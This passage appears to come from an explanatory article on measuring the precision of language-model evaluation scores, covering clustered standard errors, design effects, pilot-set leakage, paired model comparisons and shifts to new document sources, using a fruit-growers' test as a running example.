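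These values differ too much for the fruit-growing team to use one of them, and other studies show the same range. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when language models name individual people, *ρ* was 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. The team should estimate *ρ* from its own data. Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. When tests used few sources, Qiu found that multiplying the width of the ordinary confidence interval by the square root of the pilot's design effect raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. This worked for average accuracy but not for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

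A high *ρ* can have causes other than shared documents. In a third benchmark, MATH-500, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty and found a *ρ* of 0.40. The ordinary intervals worked again when every test had the same mix of subjects and levels. If the growers' test might contain many easy apple articles by chance, the team should first set fixed shares of apple, pear and plum articles, then measure how much articles on the same fruit differ.

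To check these predictions fairly, Qiu had to estimate *ρ* on a pilot set of templates and test the predictions on another set. The first split assigned templates separately at each of three difficulty levels, so no template was in both sets. But questions still leaked between the sets, because all three levels used the same 100 original questions. Nearly all of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot set also appeared in the other set, as templates of a different difficulty.

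To remove the leak, Qiu repeated the analysis with all templates from each original question on the same side of the split. The main estimate of *ρ* hardly changed, going from 0.73 to 0.74. For pass@16, however, the estimate fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Some of that change may have come from the new pilot set having fewer original questions, since a larger pilot brought the estimate back to 0.42.

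### How precise is a gain?

When the base and fine-tuned models answer the same questions, the team should subtract the base model's mark from the fine-tuned model's on each question and apply the clustered formula to the differences. This usually gives a smaller standard error than treating the two scores as independent, because both models tend to do badly on the same questions.

Clustering can still make the difference between two models' scores less precise. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro ranking, grouping questions by subject. The median *ρ* for the difference between two models was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, the median design effect was 1.9. For two pairs it was 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between those models came mostly from a few subjects. A fine-tuned model could produce the same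 pattern if it improved greatly on questions about apples but not on those about plums.

Suppose each gain in the three-test example has a clustered standard error of 3 points. Because the tests use different documents, the standard error of the difference between two gains is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, and the 95% margin is about 8 points. The 18-point difference between training and withheld articles has an interval of 10 to 26, which is clearly above zero. The 1-point difference between withheld articles and the separate corpus has an interval of −7 to 9. The team found no clear difference between these two kinds of document, but it cannot conclude that the model does equally well on both.

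Detecting a small difference between two models takes a large test. In an example by Evan Miller, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes 969 independent questions. Having each model answer every question several times can reduce the effect of randomness in its answers on the score, but the repeated answers do not count as extra questions.

None of these standard errors includes variation from the choice of corpus or the training run. If the model scores 55% on 500 questions from 50 of the association's documents, with the same design effect of 2.8, the standard error of 3.7 points measures how much the score might vary with other documents from the association. It doesn't measure how much the score would change on a government advisory service's leaflets or with another training run. The SQuAD models' scores fell by an average of 4 to 17 points depending on the new source,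 a range far larger than the sampling error in any one test. Once the team has a reasonable number of documents from the association, it would learn more from a second, separate corpus than from another thousand questions from the first.
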